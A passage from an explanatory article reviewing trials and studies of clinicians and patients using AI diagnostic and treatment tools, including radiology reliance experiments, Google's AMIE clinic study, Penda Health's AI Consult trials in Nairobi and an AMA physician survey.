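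In the American diagnosis trial of 2024, access to GPT-4 had raised scores by only two points. Training may not explain the difference, although the paper credits it when it refers to a "critical need for AI education". Both groups in Pakistan had the same 20 hours of training, so the trial measured only the effect of having the chatbot. The Pakistani doctors also used a newer model and had far more room to improve, because unassisted doctors in the American trial had already scored 74%. To measure what training adds, researchers would have to give every doctor the chatbot and randomly choose who takes the course.

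Training did not bring these doctors up to the AI's level either. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it (5.5 to 17.5). LUMS, the Lahore university that led the trial, reports that doctors still outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the work, said the AI seemed to have missed warning signs and contextual details in these cases. *D* in the formula was therefore substantial. A doctor who could recognise those cases and follow the AI on the others would have outscored it.

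It's unclear what a course should teach. It could cover better prompting, since poor prompts were one proposed explanation for the disappointing result in 2024. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tests part of that idea with chat logs from two randomised trials. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others pasted selected parts, wrote their own summary or typed short queries. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. Because doctors chose their own approach, this doesn't prove that the amount of information makes no difference, but it suggests that teaching everyone to paste in the full case would not be enough.

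How doctors read the chatbot's answers may matter more. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases while thinking aloud. The clinicians gave the chatbot plenty of detail but then scanned its reply for a single confirming point and moved on. A doctor who reads this way will miss the chatbot's best suggestions, the ones that conflict with the doctor's own view. The clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the chatbot as a specialist who needed a formal referral note.

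### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The best evidence of under-reliance comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The standard for assessing their readings was the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

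The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and fell when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident radiologists less accurate. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

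Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which by itself would only have reduced the benefit, because even a small move towards good advice helps on average. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose, for example, that half of the patients in a group have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also estimates 80%. If the two readings were independent evidence, we could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both are based on the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds little, and the true chance may be barely above 80%.

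The researchers calculate that, because of these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's opinion with their own, far more cases would suit a radiologist using AI. This calculation is hard to apply to treatment decisions. The X-ray software gives a probability for each disease, which can be used to sort cases, but a chatbot's treatment plan contains many separate actions and usually comes with no reliable probability.

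Under-reliance can also fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software for finding blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year, 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or begun checking it less carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, because a doctor can agree with the AI and be wrong. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

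### Remedies, tested and untested

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted in June 2026) reports the most direct test of a remedy, a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained doctors. The doctors worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

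The gain is useful, but the interval is wide, and the doctors saw both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The average score also doesn't show whether the lights made some doctors reject correct advice. Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot. If ChatGPT makes a mistake because of a gap in its training, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and turn the light green.

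A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its advice is right. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes an evaluation of four model families in which stated confidence tended to be too high. Checking whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly worked better in some analyses, though a model can repeat the same error every time. The clinicians Rahdari and colleagues interviewed disliked advice phrased in probabilities, so even an accurate confidence figure might need a simpler display, such as a coloured light.

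Showing sources is the most familiar safeguard, but the CORA study gives reason not to rely on it alone. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several ways of displaying AI predictions, including one that added retrieved evidence. With that display, radiologists reached 65% accuracy when the AI was right, but wrong predictions substantially lowered doctors' accuracy with every display. Chanda and colleagues suggest further safeguards, which their study did not test. Systems would warn when a search has found little and indicate whether a passage proves the answer or is only on the same subject, and doctors would have to complete an explicit check before changing an answer.

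The March 2026 trial tested having doctors form their own view before using the AI, but it included no planted errors in the AI's advice, so it provides little evidence on whether this order helps doctors resist wrong advice.

Another option is to show the AI's advice only when it is likely to help. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists, proposes showing it when the doctor is unsure and the AI is confident. In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a report of talks at a 2025 meeting, Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) report a 10-percentage-point reduction in errors for those cases. The figure comes from the radiology research, in which no software used this rule to withhold advice. A trial would need to compare the rule with always showing the advice, and include the time doctors spend stating how sure they are. A trial of chatbots would also need a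 better measure of the AI's confidence than the chatbot's own statement of it.

### Could doctors lose their skills?

All these remedies work only if the doctor can still recognise a wrong answer. If doctors lose skill through long use of AI, they will reach fewer right answers on their own and may defend those answers less often.

The best evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards.

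A fall of six percentage points means about one in five patients whose adenomas doctors would previously have found might now go undiagnosed. But the study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall. According to the review, the result is a signal that needs confirmation, and such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the loss is.

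Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from deciding whether a patient should start a blood thinner. Researchers could test whether using chatbots weakens doctors' treatment judgment by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without one for a year, then giving both groups new cases to solve without a chatbot.

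## Moving from written cases to real patients

In the Stanford-led trials, someone had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include before a doctor or GPT-4 saw the case. In a clinic, a mistake at that stage can lead to a bad decision. Doctors also have to find out what the patient wants, know which tests and specialists are available locally, and follow up to see whether the plan worked. A written case either supplies such facts or omits them, so it can't show whether a doctor or a chatbot would be better at finding them.

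### Are doctors still better at treatment decisions?

Parsons, a doctor and medical educator at the University of Virginia, accepts in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that AI sometimes beats doctors at diagnosis, which largely involves matching symptoms to familiar patterns. But Parsons argues that choosing a treatment also takes knowledge of the individual patient.

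Parsons gives the example of two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation, which may cause incontinence and affect sexual function, or choose monitoring, which means having regular tests and starting treatment only if the tumour grows. In a study that followed more than 82,000 such men for 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whichever option they chose, though it spread about twice as often in those who chose monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, and he saw a friend do badly after radiation, so his doctor recommends monitoring.

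The example doesn't show that a doctor would choose better than an AI with the same facts. Tomás's heart failure would be in his medical record, and a chatbot could ask Marcus how he felt about waiting, as a doctor who had just met him would have to. Parsons cites studies comparing doctors with AI on diagnosis but none on treatment.

On the written treatment cases, o1-preview scored far higher than doctors. But the doctors had the same facts as the model and had never met the patients, so they lacked the advantage Parsons describes. A fairer test requires real patients whom the doctors can examine and talk to.

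### Google's AMIE with 98 clinic patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice in Boston had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE, the Google system that had outscored doctors in simulated visits, asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The analysis covers the 98 patients who attended.

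The clinicians, mostly doctors but also some nurse practitioners, received the conversation and a summary. They did not see AMIE's treatment plan, which the researchers kept for comparison. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether using it led to better care.

A doctor watched each conversation through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but this was never necessary. The doctors added a clarification or correction three times, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. But the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognise that someone needed to go to hospital.

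Two other patients had to leave the study during the conversation because one raised a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health concern. Their charts listed other reasons for the visit, so a written case based on them would have started with the wrong problem.

Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), and had ranked it first for 55 (56%). These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, and the clinicians who made those diagnoses had access to AMIE's list beforehand, so the list may have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. AMIE seemed to do better on the unconfirmed diagnoses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

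Three physicians then rated AMIE's plan and the clinician's plan for each patient, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness.

This partly supports Parsons, because a practical plan depends on knowing the patient and the local health system. The researchers suggest that because AMIE could not examine patients or read their records, it considered a broader range of diseases and so proposed less economical plans. The clinician was not necessarily the patient's regular doctor, so the examination and the records may have mattered more than knowing the patient for a long time, as in the story of Tomás.

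Hiding the source of the plans worked only partly. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. Clinicians also reported in 44 of their 60 returned surveys that they had been able to read AMIE's notes. In 57% of those 44, they thought the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with clinicians who had an examination, medical records and, often, AMIE's help.

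Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which randomised 2,069 patients to use a chatbot called PreA or not. PreA took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a referral report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists also rated the coordination of care much higher with PreA. These results concern time and communication, and a shorter consultation is an improvement only if the specialist still makes the right decision.

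### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool that checks decisions as clinicians make them. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, so results from Penda may not apply to the physicians in the American trials.

The first version of the tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinical officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then redesigned it to run in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means that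 GPT-4o found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can choose to open. The officer must read a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the advice right. It first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back, a problem that doesn't arise in a written-case trial. The designers also had to limit how often red alerts appeared for gaps in the patient's history, because officers may start ignoring a tool that interrupts too much.

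Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The researchers estimated that it prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. These figures imply that the reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, so probably many of the errors were too minor to affect recovery. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

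Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. They also had language models grade the visits. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader and 13% with physicians, so an AI grader may overstate the benefit of AI advice.

The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill researchers suspect in colonoscopy. But officers may also have learned which details to type to avoid the alert.

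### Better plans, but no clear improvement in health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested nearly the same tool in a randomised trial, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the study one of the first randomised trials worldwide to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

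The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful event. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

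The table separates what officers decided from what happened to patients. An odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with AI Consult, and one below 1 means it was less common.

| | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Officers' decisions** | | |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
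| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Treatment started for newly diagnosed high blood pressure | 0.68 | 0.37 to 1.23 |
| **Patients' health** | | |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

Experts found the improvement in decisions by rating 2,000 sets of notes. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so part of the gain may be in their notes rather than in the care they gave. The more specific measures, such as correct antibiotic use, showed no clear improvement, but they involved too few patients to rule one out.

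Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds were lower. This discrepancy probably arose because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 to the AI group and 585 to the other. If failures were more common at clinics that supplied more patients to the AI group, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment allows for such differences, as the treatment trial's model did for easy and hard cases.

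After adjustment, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The starting rate was about 20 per 1,000, so five fewer would be a worthwhile gain for a tool that cost four cents per patient to run. But Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was too small to confirm this smaller reduction. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

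The low failure rate also helps explain how plans could improve without a visible effect on health. Most patients had infections or other short-term complaints, and about 98% in each group had no treatment failure. A better decision about blood pressure or diabetes might prevent illness years later, but a 14-day trial would miss that benefit. Penda also audits its officers' work regularly, so there may have been less to correct than in other clinics.

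Individual stories can seem more dramatic. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's heart and credits AI Consult with catching a possible defect that Njeri would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The alert may have mattered a great deal for that child, but a trial of common complaints could easily include too few such cases to change the average.

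The paper's abstract says that AI assistance "was safe", but according to its discussion, the trial could not detect rare severe harms and did not establish that the two groups were equally safe. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

Officers followed the advice in those alerts fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 28%. Since most of the advice was good, the main problem was probably under-reliance, as it had been for the dermatology doctors who used CORA. Patients might have benefited more from a tool that officers followed more often.

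The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing the tool, but had no part in designing the trial or analysing its results. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### How many doctors use AI?

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says that 81% "use AI in their practices". According to the survey report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, that figure covers "any awareness or use" and includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The report found that 72% had brought at least one use of AI into their work, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

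The 72% figure is a poor measure of how many doctors ask a chatbot what to do for a patient, because the survey counts any of 17 uses, including translation and billing.

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
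| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Advice on choosing a treatment is not among the most common uses. A doctor who asks for a summary of the standard of care may apply it to a particular patient, so the 39% probably includes some treatment decisions, but the survey can't show how many. Participation was voluntary, and doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

Clinicians' use of a tool can also decline after it is introduced. In an emergency department pilot, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, clinicians used the system less and less over four weeks.

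### Can patients skip the doctor?

In its release, Stanford Medicine warned patients not to use a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. The treatment trial could not test that advice because everyone who used GPT-4 in it was a doctor and could recognise at least some bad suggestions.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots with users who had no medical training. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and recruited 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or any source the person chose, such as an internet search. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care.

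| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better on either question than those who used a source of their choice. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article about the research, adds that chatbot users were less likely than the others to identify the condition. The researchers make a stronger claim on their own web page, that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That fits the result for naming a condition, but the groups did not clearly differ on where to seek care.

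Participants using the chatbots did not match the chatbots' own scores because they had to decide which symptoms to mention and then pick out the important part of the reply. When the researchers tested a chatbot alone, they gave it the whole scenario. According to Gavi, the chatbots often mentioned the relevant condition, but participants did not always include it in their final answers.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose a chatbot names the right condition in 70% of conversations because some users leave out a key symptom, and when it does, users pick that condition from its suggestions half the time. Only 35% of users will end up with the right answer, even though the chatbot would have been right in nearly every case given a full description.

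Doctors fail to use some of a chatbot's knowledge in the same way, as the first diagnosis trial showed, but they have more medical knowledge of their own than patients do. They know that a sudden severe headache needs different questions from a dull one, and they can often tell which of five suggested diseases is dangerous. A doctor commenting in BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that patients may leave out relevant symptoms at first and include distracting details, because they don't know what matters. Chatbots do much better with patients simulated by AI than with real people. Bean and colleagues similarly found that neither medical knowledge tests nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw.

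Choosing the right level of care is closer to a treatment decision than naming a disease, and the chatbots were much worse at it, even when tested without a user. A later test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, points to the same weakness. According to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*, the service recommended less urgent care in 52% of cases that physicians judged to be emergencies. It recognised some clear emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but sometimes missed early respiratory failure and a dangerous complication of diabetes. This was a structured test, so it doesn't show how often real users would have stayed at home.

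The participants in the British trial were acting out scenarios, and the three chatbots they used are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions. AMIE's results in Boston suggest that a system designed to interview patients can gather enough information to list the right diagnosis most of the time. But every patient there talked to AMIE while a doctor watched and had an appointment with a clinician within days, so the study doesn't support skipping that appointment.
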